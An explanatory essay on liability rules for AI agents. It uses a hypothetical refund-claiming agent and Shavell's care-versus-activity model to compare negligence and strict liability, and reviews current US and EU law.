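# Liability rules for AI agents: controlling how often they act as well as how carefully

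## Negligence, strict liability and the deployers of AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, with little or no approval of each one. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a language model that writes text on request to a copilot, and an agent to an autopilot. Suppose a firm uses an agent to claim refunds for customers, who give it access to their order histories. The agent looks for late parcels and double charges, checks each possible claim against the receipt, the courier's record and the merchant's refund policy, and then files it with the merchant. Most claims are right, but a few are still wrong, perhaps because the courier logged the wrong day or the merchant had already sent a replacement that no record showed. The merchant then spends staff time finding the mistake, or pays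 out money it did not owe. The refund firm bears none of that cost unless the law makes it pay.

Courts have two main rules for deciding whether it must. Under negligence, the firm pays only for harm that results from a failure to take due care, which is the level of care a court requires. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm its claims do even if it took due care. Most of the debate about AI and liability concerns careless firms, or firms whose carelessness nobody can prove. The refund firm poses a different problem, because it is careful. If it files every claim with due care, what stops it from filing too many? (Too many means more than would be worth filing if the firm had to count the merchants' losses along with its own costs.)

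### Due care and the Hand formula

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay compensation. Most accident cases are negligence cases, in which the victim has to prove four things: the defendant owed the victim a duty to take care, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, the breach caused the accident, and the victim suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

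For breach there is a well-known piece of algebra. The American judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Write B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of the accident that it would prevent and L for the loss if the accident happens. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

B < P × L.

Herbosch writes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that liability arises only where prevention would have cost less than the expected harm.

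Suppose a builder with scaffolding over a pavement can hang a net that costs $40 a day and lowers the daily chance of a $100,000 injury by one in a thousand. The net prevents $100 of expected harm a day, so due care requires it. A second net under the first also costs $40 a day but lowers the chance by only a further one in ten thousand, which prevents $10 of expected harm. A builder who leaves out the second net has still taken due care, so if a brick gets through the first and injures a passer-by, the passer-by bears the loss. The expected harm that remains after due care is called residual harm, and under negligence victims bear it.

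The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. Suppose an extra check on a claim costs c and lowers the chance of a wrong claim from p to q, and a wrong claim costs the merchant L. Due care requires the check if c < (p − q) × L, regardless of the number of claims. A careful firm adds checks until the next one fails this test. If the chance of error at that point is q, the merchant still has an expected loss of q × L per claim.

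Fault is also hard to prove, because a wrong claim from a well-checked agent looks just like one from a badly checked agent. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts can often infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That seems right for red lights, but it works less well for an agent that makes mistakes at some steady rate even when carefully deployed, since a single mistake is then weak evidence of fault. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's fault caused it. If skipping a check doubled the refund agent's error rate, a merchant would recover half the loss on each wrong claim. This approach helps with careless firms but doesn't address the harm that careful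 firms still cause.

Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) gives the familiar examples of dynamite users and lion tamers, who pay when someone gets hurt, however well they handled the explosive or the animal. If the rule applied to the refund firm, the firm would bear q × L for every claim instead of the merchant.

Products liability, the body of law on defective goods, sits somewhere between the two rules. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, meaning a flaw that crept in during production. For a design defect, a court generally asks whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which comes close to the negligence question. Herbosch points out that most bad outputs of AI systems originate in training and that courts usually treat them as design defects. So a regime that many people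 call strict often ends up back at reasonableness. (Herbosch would change this by treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect.)

### Developers, deployers and victims

The developer is whoever built the model. The deployer is the person or firm that puts an agent to work under its own authority, here the refund firm. Real supply chains can be longer, with separate companies hosting the model and adapting it to a trade.

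Victims differ in how far they chose to be exposed to an AI system. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in the treatment. The merchants are more like the patient. They never agreed to deal with the agent, and they have no contract with the refund firm that would let them charge it for the trouble. In tort theory, they are strangers to the firm. They can tighten the refund terms in their contracts with their own customers, but that burdens honest customers as well.

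Herbosch argues on economic grounds that developers should bear primary responsibility. They choose the training data and the safeguards, can usually reduce the risk most cheaply, and can spread the cost through their prices. Deployers also bear responsibility where they understand the risk, like a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool with full knowledge of its error rate. This argument is mainly about the accuracy of each act. A better model makes each refund claim more likely to be right, but the refund firm decides how many customers to sign up and how doubtful a claim it will still send. The developer could cap or price usage, but it would rarely know which claims were doubtful. By the same reasoning, the deployer is the natural party to bear any rule that limits the number of claims.

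### When the only loss is money

In the refund example, the merchants lose money, but no one is injured and no property is damaged. Lawyers call this purely economic loss. American courts often find that a defendant had no duty to take care against it, in which case they don't consider whether the defendant took due care. This is a serious complication for many other uses of agents too.

The California Supreme Court explained why negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses in a case about a gas storage facility outside Los Angeles, which leaked for four months in 2015 and 2016. About 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses sued the gas company in negligence for the income they lost when their customers left. Justice Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, wrote for the court that the company had no tort duty to guard against such losses, and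 that recovery for them is "the exception, not the rule". Financial losses spread from one business to its suppliers and their employees. The plaintiffs proposed limiting recovery to businesses within five miles of the leak, but the court saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one at 5.1. The main exception is a "special relationship", where someone mishandles a transaction that was meant to benefit the plaintiff. For example, a notary who prepares a will carelessly can owe the intended heir the lost inheritance.

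One of the reasons directly concerns the number of acts. Cuéllar quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, on the danger that open-ended liability creates "exaggerated pressure to avoid an activity altogether". Judges who deny liability for this reason are considering how much of an activity people will undertake, but their concern is that there would be too little of it.

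The reach of the no-duty rule is disputed. In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth (2016), who was the reporter (lead drafter) for the Restatement's volume on economic harm, thinks that many courts state the rule far too broadly. On this account, a duty to avoid causing financial loss needs a specific ground, but courts should approach new cases agnostically, with no presumption against the plaintiff. Farnsworth gives two main reasons for withholding tort liability: the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract, or the liability would get out of control.

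Neither reason fits the refund firm very well. A wrong claim costs one merchant a definite sum, so the loss doesn't spread to others, and the merchant has a contract with the customer but none with the firm. Farnsworth also recognises a duty where a defendant acts in order to give the plaintiff something to rely on, as an accountant does with an audit report for an investor. A merchant could argue that a refund claim is similar, since the firm sends it so that the merchant will act on it. But a demand for money is very different from an audit, and merchants can check their own records, so a court might well reject the argument. Cuéllar's opinion expressly leaves open whether the line-drawing problems persist in cyberspace. A merchant who sued in negligence today could not count on the court finding a duty, though a firm that knowingly files false claims is liable for fraud regardless.

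This limits any comparison of liability rules for agents. Without a duty, negligence controls neither the number of claims nor the care that goes into them, and a firm that skipped every check would owe the merchants nothing in negligence. To compare negligence with strict liability, one has to assume that a court or statute has recognised a duty covering the loss, or consider agents that injure people or damage property. Physical harm arises in only a small fraction of AI applications, as Herbosch notes, so the assumption is a large one. Switching to strict liability would not remove the problem by itself, because a legislature would still have to write the rule to cover lost money.

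What counts as harm also matters, because, according to an argument from economists that Farnsworth reports, one party's financial loss is often another's gain. If a bridge collapses and diners go to a different restaurant, its owner gains roughly what the first restaurant's owner loses. Similarly, a wrongly paid refund makes the merchant poorer and the customer richer by the same amount, but nobody gains from the hours the merchant's staff spend on the claim. An economist asking whether the firm files too many claims would therefore count the handling costs in full and treat the refund mostly as a transfer. Farnsworth gives the argument little weight as an account of the law, because courts do not rely on it and also care about unjust transfers. The argument matters much more for measuring the right number of claims.

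### The law in December 2026

In the United States, negligence is the default basis of liability for harm from AI agents, with products liability as a second route against their makers. Och (2026) reports in *Negligence & AI* that no comprehensive federal statute covers AI harms and that plaintiffs increasingly plead negligence. The Trump administration favors relying on existing law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks arguing that existing liability law will work better than new rules. Eastland also finds few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent, or on how careful a company has to be. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the system itself, according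 to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

American courts seem unlikely to adopt strict liability on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably will not impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo was speaking of makers, but the case seems even weaker for a firm that files refund claims, which has less in common with keeping wild animals, a traditional ground for strict liability. Scholars disagree more about what the rule ought to be. Henderson opposes strict liability across the board, arguing that AI activities vary too much in their risks and that the ordinary rules have coped with new technologies before. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence for some applications and strict liability or special statutes for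 others. Congress could settle the matter, and one draft bill would hold developers liable even if they took reasonable care, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

European law has moved further, though mostly for manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that come onto the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (a correction published in May 2026 fixed the date). It counts software as a product. The victim has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Liability falls first on the manufacturer. A deployer that rents a finished agent normally doesn't count as a manufacturer, but one that develops an agent for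 its own use does, as does one that substantially modifies someone else's agent and then puts it into service.

Even then, the merchants would recover nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Financial loss counts only where it follows from one of these kinds of damage. An agent that gets a few claims wrong may also not be defective, since the test is whether it provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

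In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, an AI Liability Directive, which would have affected deployers more directly. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page describes its two main tools, a rebuttable presumption of causality and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. These would have made fault easier to establish or to connect with the harm, but they would not have made careful deployers liable. Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability on the operators of high-risk AI systems, a group that would probably not have included a refund firm. The Commission approved the proposal's withdrawal in July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official that October. The Product Liability Directive leaves national rules on fault in place, so a European merchant with a wrong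 refund claim has to rely on the law of its own country, and countries differ on whether a careless stranger owes anything for lost money.

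## Why negligence leaves the number of acts uncontrolled

Merchants today mostly have no right to due care from the refund firm. Suppose a court or legislature gave them one. As long as the firm checked each claim properly, it would still pay nothing for any harm its claims still caused, so it could ignore that harm when deciding whether to file another thousand.

The economist Steven Shavell gave this argument its standard mathematical form in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He describes motorists who, under negligence, drive with due care but go out "on a mere whim" because they do not have to pay for the extra risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability they would pay for every pedestrian they hit, so they would drive only when the trip was worth more to them than the expected harm. The mathematics is short and mainly useful for working out how much the problem matters.

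### The model

Write x for the care level, meaning the precautions an injurer takes in each act, and y for the activity level, meaning the number of acts. Let a(x, y) be what the activity is worth to the injurer in money, after the cost of care. It grows with the number of acts up to some point, after which one more act is more trouble than it is worth. Let l(x) be the expected harm to other people per act, which falls as care rises. Social welfare is then

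W(x, y) = a(x, y) − y · l(x).

The model treats harm as proportional to the number of acts, which is about right for driving. According to *Sharing Residual Liability*, a later paper on the same problem, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is roughly ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. A later section covers cases where harm grows faster than the number of acts. The model ignores legal costs, risk aversion and the distribution of wealth.

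With no liability, the injurer maximises a(x, y) alone. Care only costs money, so it takes none, and it keeps adding acts until the next one is worth nothing to the injurer.

Under negligence, the injurer owes y · l(x) if x falls short of the due-care level, written x̄, and owes nothing otherwise. Suppose the court sets x̄ at the efficient level x*, the care level that maximises W together with some number of acts y*. A careless injurer pays for all the harm and so ends up with W, which can never be more than a(x*, y*) − y* · l(x*). By taking due care and performing the same y* acts, the injurer would keep the whole of a(x*, y*). So a rational injurer takes due care, and takes no more than that, because extra care would bring no extra protection. The injurer is then left to choose y so as to maximise

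a(x̄, y),

and l has dropped out. The injurer adds acts until the next one is worth nothing after the cost of care. Welfare is highest earlier, at the point where the next act is worth exactly l(x̄), the harm it is expected to do.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays y · l(x) regardless of care, and so maximises a(x, y) − y · l(x). This is the same as maximising social welfare, W, so the injurer picks both x* and y*. This gives Shavell's first proposition, that if the victims are strangers and only injurers can affect the risk, strict liability is efficient, negligence is worse, and no liability is worse still.

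Courts also need less information under strict liability. They have to measure the harm, whereas under negligence they also have to determine the efficient level of care and how much care the injurer took.

The argument holds even if y isn't a count of acts. Shavell points out that the activity level causes trouble because courts leave it out of due care, which they do mostly because they would struggle to say what the right level is. Anything else they leave out causes the same trouble, such as how often a driver glances at the mirror or how much a company spends on safety research. Feldman's *Equilibria under negligence liability*, which disputes some standard claims about models of this kind, describes the usual convention as using "care" for precautions that can be observed and "activity" for those that can't. An AI agent's number of acts may not fit this definition of "activity", since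 a server log could record exactly how many claims the agent filed.

### The refund firm in numbers

Suppose a wrong claim costs a merchant $50 in staff time. Without checks, one claim in ten is wrong, so each claim does $5 of expected harm. A check that costs $1 cuts the error rate to one in twenty-five and the expected harm to $2. The check prevents $3 of expected harm for $1, so due care requires it.

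Let y be the number of claims filed per day, in thousands, and let the firm's gross benefit be 10y − y²/2, in thousands of dollars per day. The first claim is worth $10 to the firm, and the value of each further claim falls by $1 for every thousand filed, because the firm files the most valuable claims first. For simplicity, let every claim be equally likely to be wrong, though in practice later claims would probably be more doubtful. Refunds that a merchant owed don't count as harm, and refunds paid by mistake are left out because they are transfers.

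| Rule | What the firm maximises | Claims a day | Firm's gain a day | Merchants' uncompensated loss a day | Welfare a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10y − y²/2 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | 10y − y²/2 − y | 9,000 | $40,500 | $18,000 | $22,500 |
| Strict liability | 10y − y²/2 − y − 2y | 7,000 | $24,500 | $0 | $24,500 |

The 8,000th claim is worth $2 to the firm and costs $1 to check, so under negligence the firm files it and gains $1. The merchants lose $2 on average, which leaves everyone together $1 worse off. No court would find the firm at fault, because it checked the claim exactly as it should have. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives a similar example, in which driving carefully costs the driver $50 a trip and still does $70 of expected harm. Under negligence, the driver makes every trip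 worth more than $50 to him, although only trips worth more than $120 are worth making.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from care. Moving from no liability to negligence adds $22,500 a day to total welfare, and moving from negligence to strict liability adds only another $2,000. The choice between the two rules matters much more to the parties, because strict liability makes the merchants $18,000 a day better off and the firm $16,000 a day worse off. Firms and merchants are therefore likely to argue fiercely about the rule even where it has little effect on total welfare.

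### Why the best standard of care is stricter than efficient care

If a court can't control the number of acts directly, it can still make each act more expensive by demanding more care. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best due-care standard is above x* for this reason. Write y(x̄) for the number of acts that an injurer performs under the standard x̄. As the court tightens the standard, welfare changes at the rate

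Wₓ − y′(x̄) · l(x̄),

where Wₓ is the effect of more care with the number of acts held fixed. If the cost of care is so much per act, Wₓ is zero at x*, because there the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of harm. The other term is positive, since y′ is negative: a stricter standard means fewer acts, and each act that disappears was doing l of harm for almost no private gain. So a small step beyond efficient care costs next to nothing and removes some acts that weren't worth performing.

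Suppose the refund firm could use a more thorough check that costs $2.10 instead of $1 and leaves only $1 of expected harm. This check costs $1.10 more than the basic one but prevents only $1 more harm, so it fails the Hand formula. If a court requires it anyway, the firm files 7,900 claims a day instead of 9,000, and daily welfare rises from $22,500 to about $23,300. The drop in claims adds about $1,600, while the ten cents wasted on each remaining claim subtracts about $800.

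Requiring the thorough check is a clumsy way to reduce the number of claims, and its effect is limited. If the thorough check cost more than about $2.22, welfare would be lower than with the basic check.

Whether the firm meets the stricter standard depends on the damages it owes if it is negligent. If it must pay for all the harm its claims do, using only the basic $1 check costs it $3 a claim, including $2 in damages, so it will comply for $2.10 instead. But a court might award damages only for the extra harm that the missing check would have prevented. (The proportional awards that Herbosch suggests would have the same result here.) The firm then pays $1 for the basic check and $1 in damages on each claim, which is ten cents less than complying. It files 8,000 claims and welfare is $24,000, higher than if it had complied, because the damages act as a partial charge on every claim.

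Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) describes both ways of measuring damages and uses full harm, on the grounds that courts often know too little to work out the difference. Tabbach's *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity* (2008) finds that injurers still obey a standard slightly above efficient care if the precaution has a one-off cost, however often they act.

Precautions with a one-off cost raise a different difficulty, because whether one is worth buying depends on how often the firm uses it. Nussim and Tabbach (2009) argue in *A revised model of unilateral accidents* that, in general, nobody can define due care without settling the right number of acts at the same time. Suppose the refund firm can rent a fraud-detection tool for $6,000 a day, whatever the number of claims. With the $1 check alone, the remaining harm is $2 a claim, and the tool cuts it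 to $1. The best outcome is for the firm to rent the tool and file 8,000 claims, which gives welfare of $26,000. If a court requires every refund firm to use the tool, the firm rents it but files 9,000 claims, and welfare is $25,500.

But a court might require the tool only of firms that file more than 6,000 claims a day, the point above which it pays for itself. The firm would then gain more by stopping at 6,000 claims and going without the tool, making $36,000 a day instead of $34,500. Welfare would fall to $24,000. Here negligence produces too few acts, the possibility named in the title of *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*. So the usual conclusion, that negligence leads to too many acts, depends on the standard of care staying the same as the firm grows.

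### How large the loss is

To see how the loss depends on the circumstances, let the gross benefit be 10y − ky²/2, where k measures how quickly further claims lose value. Write c for the cost of the check and l for the residual harm per claim. Under negligence, the firm files claims until 10 − ky = c, so y = (10 − c)/k. Under strict liability it stops when 10 − ky = c + l, so y = (10 − c − l)/k. Negligence therefore leads to l/k too many claims. The earliest of these barely reduces welfare at all, and the last one, which is worth nothing to the firm after the check, reduces it by the full l. The average is l/2, so the total loss is

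(l/k) × (l/2) = l²/2k.

With l = 2 and k = 1 this gives 2, or $2,000 a day, matching the table. The cost of the check does not appear in the formula, so cheaper checking doesn't reduce the loss unless it also leads the firm to make fewer mistakes.

The best attainable welfare is (10 − c − l)²/2k. Dividing the loss by this gives the share of the attainable welfare that negligence throws away:

(l/(10 − c − l))².

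For the refund firm this is (2/7)², or about 8%. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a whole-number example with a similar result. A person gets a total benefit of 40 from doing something once, 60 from doing it twice, 69 from three times and 71 from four. Each time requires care costing 3 and still causes expected harm of 10. Doing it twice is best and yields welfare of 34. Under negligence the person does it three times, which yields welfare of 30, about 12% less.

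The share doesn't depend on k. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, so that ten times as many claims are worth filing, negligence leads to 90,000 claims a day where 70,000 would be best. The loss rises from $2,000 to $20,000 a day, but the best attainable welfare also rises tenfold. This seems important for agents, since it means that a large number of acts does not by itself make negligence a worse rule in proportion to what is at stake. (The absolute loss still matters if switching to a different rule has a fixed cost, like the cost of passing a statute and setting up a claims process.)

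Residual harm makes a much bigger difference. If the check left only $1 of harm per claim, negligence would lose less than 2% of the attainable welfare. With $4 of harm it would lose 64%. With $4.50 it would lose all of it, so a ban on refund agents would do just as well, and with any more harm a ban would be better. Shavell draws the same contrast between blasting, which does a lot of harm even when the blasters are careful, and everyday activities such as mowing a lawn or playing catch, where it hardly matters if people do slightly too much.

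Legal costs could easily outweigh a gain of 8%. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system uses up a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. Under strict liability, the refund firm would owe merchants $14,000 a day for 280 wrong claims. If negligence had no legal costs, strict liability would be better only if settling each wrong claim cost the two sides less than about $7 in total. Ordinary litigation costs far more, though an automatic credit to the merchant's account might not. Negligence also has legal costs, because merchants will sometimes sue without knowing whether the firm was careful, and courts must examine its checks. Shavell thinks either rule could be the more expensive one.

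The formula also treats the injurer's benefit as the whole benefit, but some acts bring an unpriced benefit, which is a gain to other people who don't pay the actor for it. Suppose each refund claim gave the public $2 of unpriced benefit, perhaps because merchants who face more claims switch to more reliable couriers. Then 9,000 claims would be the right number, and the firm would make that many under negligence but 2,000 too few under strict liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, raise the related worry that unpredictable court awards deter firms from starting activities that may be worth more to society than to the firms. The case for strict liability depends quite heavily on how much unpriced benefit refund claims bring, which is an empirical question.

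### When victims also choose how much to do

Merchants can also affect the risk, though the discussion so far has treated them as passive. A merchant can take more care by keeping better delivery records, and can change its activity level by sending more or fewer parcels with a courier whose records are unreliable.

A court can give victims a reason to take care by adding a defense of contributory negligence to strict liability, so that the injurer pays for all the harm unless the victim was careless. Victims who take due care are then fully compensated, so they have no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk. Under negligence, victims bear the harm that occurs even when injurers take due care, so they choose the right number of acts given what injurers do, but injurers act too often.

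Shavell illustrates this with a case in which each side either engages in its activity or stays out. If both engage, care costs the injurers 3 and the victims 2, and 6 of expected harm remains, for a total of 11. If only one side engages, there is no risk and nobody needs to take care. Suppose the activity is worth 35 to injurers and 8 to victims. Victims should then stay out, because the 8 they gain is less than the 11 in added costs. Under strict liability they engage anyway, because they bear only the 2 for their own care. If instead the activity is worth 8 to injurers and 25 to victims, injurers should stay out, but under negligence they engage because they bear only the 3 for their own care.

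Could some cleverer rule get both sides right? Shavell proves that no liability rule can, if it depends only on the harm and on how much care each side took. Write s for the victim's care and t for the victim's activity level, and let h(s, t) be what the activity is worth to the victim. Accidents need both parties, so expected harm is y · t · l(x, s), and welfare is

W = a(x, y) + h(s, t) − y · t · l(x, s).

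Under any rule of this kind, the injurer's expected payment is y · t · q(x, s), where q depends on the rule. It equals l under strict liability, 0 under negligence if the injurer is careful, and l/2 under a rule that splits the harm equally. Suppose some rule leads both sides to the best levels of care and activity.

- The injurer picks y to maximise a(x*, y) − y · t* · q. The best y maximises a(x*, y) − y · t* · l. Both give the same answer only if q = l.
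- The victim bears whatever the injurer doesn't pay, and so picks t to maximise h(s*, t) − y* · t · (l − q). The best t maximises h(s*, t) − y* · t · l. Both give the same answer only if q = 0.

Both conditions can hold only if l is zero, in which case there was no accident problem to begin with. Each side has to bear the whole loss in order to choose the right number of acts, and a payment from one to the other can't make both of them bear it. (The proof doesn't cover money that goes to the state, so a tax on the injurer's acts combined with negligence can avoid the problem.)

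The practical choice therefore depends on whose activity is more important to limit. Shavell thinks it is usually the injurer's, partly because people who risk death or serious injury will be careful about exposing themselves whatever compensation the law promises. This reason doesn't apply to the merchants, who lose only money and would be fully compensated. Shavell's 1980 article contains a better reason. He notes that in the traditional areas of strict liability, such as keeping wild animals, the activity is unusual and the victims are just going about their normal lives. Merchants who sell and post goods are doing the same. Strict liability might lead some of them to use unreliable couriers a bit too often, but that seems a smaller problem than thousands of unwanted claims.

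### Customers and strangers

The refund firm sells a service, but market competition would not by itself reduce the number of claims under negligence to the number under strict liability. Suppose that many such firms compete, that filing costs nothing apart from the check, and that the benefit 10y − y²/2 now goes to the customers who buy the service. Competition pushes the price down to cost. Under negligence a claim costs customers $1, the price of the check, and they buy 9,000 a day. Under strict liability the price also has to cover $2 of expected damages, so it is $3 and they buy 7,000. Both numbers are the same as before, but they now result from customers responding to the price.

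Now suppose a wrong claim hurts the customer instead of the merchant, perhaps because merchants close the accounts of customers who make wrong claims. The expected loss is still $5 without the check and $2 with it. A customer who knows this considers what Shavell calls the full price, the market price plus the expected loss the customer will bear. Under negligence that is $1 + $2 = $3, so customers buy 7,000 claims, the right number. They take the harm into account even without strict liability because it falls on them.

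But they do need to know about it. The table gives the number of claims a day, with welfare in brackets. It follows Shavell's ranking of the rules, using the refund numbers.

| Who bears the loss | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who know each firm's risk | 7,000 ($24,500) | 7,000 ($24,500) | 7,000 ($24,500) |
| Customers who know only the average risk | 5,000 ($12,500) | 7,000 ($24,500) | 7,000 ($24,500) |
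| Customers who think the risk is a quarter of its true size | 8,750 ($5,500) | 8,500 ($23,400) | 7,000 ($24,500) |
| Strangers, such as the merchants | 10,000 ($0) | 9,000 ($22,500) | 7,000 ($24,500) |

If customers can see each firm's error rate, the market works even without liability. Even if a firm that skips the check charges nothing, its full price is $5, so it loses its customers to firms whose full price is $3. If customers know only the average error rate, a firm that pays for checks can't charge more for them, so no firm checks. Either kind of liability makes firms check. If customers also underestimate the average, they buy too many claims under negligence. Only strict liability then gives the right number, because the price includes the harm even when customers underestimate it.

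Shavell suggests that people understand the risks of simple things like hammers fairly well and those of drugs or complicated machines rather badly, and that commercial buyers usually know more than consumers do. An agent's error rate on refund claims is probably hard for customers to judge, as the risks of drugs are. A large company can measure the rate because it files thousands of claims, but a consumer can't measure it from a single claim for a late parcel.

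The price also controls only what people buy, not how often they use it. Shavell's example is a power mower. If the manufacturer compensates careful users for every injury, the price of a mower reflects the risk, but once people own one they have no reason to mow less often. Similarly, a business that rents an agent for a flat monthly fee would have little reason to run it less if the developer had to cover every loss the agent caused the business. If the business bears those losses itself and knows how likely they are, it will run the agent the right amount as far as its own losses are concerned.

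None of this helps the merchants, because they buy nothing from the refund firm and so can't switch to a more careful competitor, however well they understand the risk. The firm's customers have no reason to care about the merchants' staff time. The merchants could pay the firm to file fewer claims, or agree on a fee for each wrong one, and a marketplace that handles millions of orders might manage such a deal. Shavell assumes that these deals don't happen, because each injurer would find it very hard to reach an agreement with every potential victim. That assumption seems realistic for thousands of small shops that each lose a few dollars a day.

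## Whether courts can judge how often someone should act

So far, courts have looked only at how carefully the refund firm files its claims, not at how many it files. If a court could also decide that 7,000 claims a day was reasonable and 9,000 was not, the firm would have to meet both standards to escape liability, and the extra claims would stop. Shavell accepts this in a footnote to the 1980 article. The case against negligence therefore depends on whether courts are unable to judge how often someone should act or have just seldom tried. The answer may differ for AI agents, because they can keep far better records than motorists do.

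### Two definitions of activity level

If activity level means the number of acts, a driver's mileage is activity and slowing down for bends is care. Dari Mattiacci argues in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* that this definition doesn't separate the two, because any precaution against accidents fits both descriptions. For example, a man can cycle home from work on a long but safe cycle track or on a shorter, more dangerous route along the highway. If he takes the highway less often, he does less of a risky activity, but he also takes a precaution, which adds some time to his trip. Similarly, a railway that runs fewer trains between two cities reduces its activity and also takes a costly precaution against accidents.

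In Dari Mattiacci's own definition, care consists of the precautions that courts consider when they judge negligence, and the activity level consists of those they leave out. If a judge would hold the choice of route against the cyclist, the route is a matter of care. Negligence therefore fails to control the activity level by definition, and the open question is which decisions courts leave out. It is simpler to keep the everyday meaning of activity level, the number of acts, and to ask separately whether courts examine that number.

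The table describes six decisions in both ways. The last three concern common settings on an AI agent. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent can take in a given period, a spending cap stops it once it has spent a set sum, and an approval threshold makes it ask a person before certain actions, such as filing a doubtful claim.

| Decision | Described as activity | Described as lack of care | Do courts examine it? |
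|---|---|---|---|
| A driver takes a scenic detour | More miles | Not taking the short road | Hardly ever |
| A club plays cricket next to a road | More matches | Not playing somewhere safer | Yes, if the risk is substantial |
| A company sells a drug that is too dangerous for anyone | More packets sold | Not withdrawing the drug | Yes |
| A firm runs an agent without a rate limit | More claims | Not setting a limit | No clear precedent |
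| A firm runs an agent without a spending cap | More purchases | Not setting a budget | No clear precedent |
| A firm runs an agent without an approval threshold | More claims | Not having a person review doubtful claims | Probably, because particular claims are at issue |

The everyday definitions don't determine which of the two descriptions is right. Dari Mattiacci's does, but only once a court has ruled, so it doesn't help a firm that wants to know in advance. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan discusses a version of the scenic detour in which a truck driver goes the long way to the grocery store because it is a bit prettier. The detour exposes pedestrians to a risk of death for very little benefit, yet Ramakrishnan thinks few judges, if any, would let a jury find the driver negligent for it.

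Gilles (1992), in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, had already noticed that the two labels overlap when an activity has a close substitute, such as cycling instead of driving. Gilles also gave many examples of American courts judging activity levels, and concluded that they did so considerably more than scholars had recognised.

Dari Mattiacci argues that courts examine some of these decisions and not others because each further precaution they examine takes time and evidence. They should leave out precautions that are hard to verify and make little difference to accidents, and negligence should cover more as verification gets easier. Shavell similarly predicts that courts will include the activity level in due care where they can easily tell what it ought to be. The 1980 article gives the example of coming to the nuisance, a doctrine that applies when someone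 moves next to, say, a pig farm and then complains about the smell. Courts can hold the move itself against the newcomer, however carefully the newcomer behaves afterwards.

### What a court would have to know

To hold the refund firm liable for filing too many claims, a court would have to know how many it filed. Shavell notes that courts could find it difficult to count a driver's miles or a pedestrian's walks. An agent's actions should be easy to count if the firm keeps a log and hands it over. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a fault inquiry works best where courts can reconstruct how a person and an AI system divided the planning, and that strict liability serves victims better where that evidence is missing.

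Some of the evidence may well be missing. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer who offers a model through an online interface can log how people use it, while victims of a model that anyone can download will often struggle to show that it was involved. The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to collect evidence about their own risks. If courts began to judge volume, a refund firm would have a reason to keep worse records, unless courts also presumed the worst about firms that had none.

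The court would also have to know whether 9,000 was too many. In principle it could use the Hand formula, treating not filing a claim as the precaution. The burden B is then what the firm gives up by not filing, and P × L is the total harm expected from the claim after the usual check. Not filing the 8,000th claim would cost the firm $1 and prevent $2 of harm, so filing it is negligent. Not filing the 6,000th would cost $3 and prevent the same $2, so filing it is not negligent. If a court did this for every claim, it would arrive at exactly 7,000.

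So the formula itself doesn't stop courts from controlling the number of acts, but they lack B, the value of each act to the person who performs it. Only the truck driver knows how much the view was worth. A firm's benefits are easier to measure. If the refund firm keeps a fifth of each refund as commission, the log will show that the 8,000th claim is for a refund of $10, which earns the firm $2. The log may also help with the other side of the formula, since *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses that the Hand formula needs, in a form that plaintiffs can demand as evidence.

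Even with perfect figures, it is hard to imagine a judge applying the formula this way. The firm would be negligent for pursuing a $10 refund, although merchants owe such refunds in 24 of 25 cases. The customer has a right to the $10, though an economist would treat it as a transfer, and the ruling would in effect bar customers from using an agent to claim refunds under $15. A judge would probably be more comfortable limiting acts that nobody has a right to demand, such as sending advertisements.

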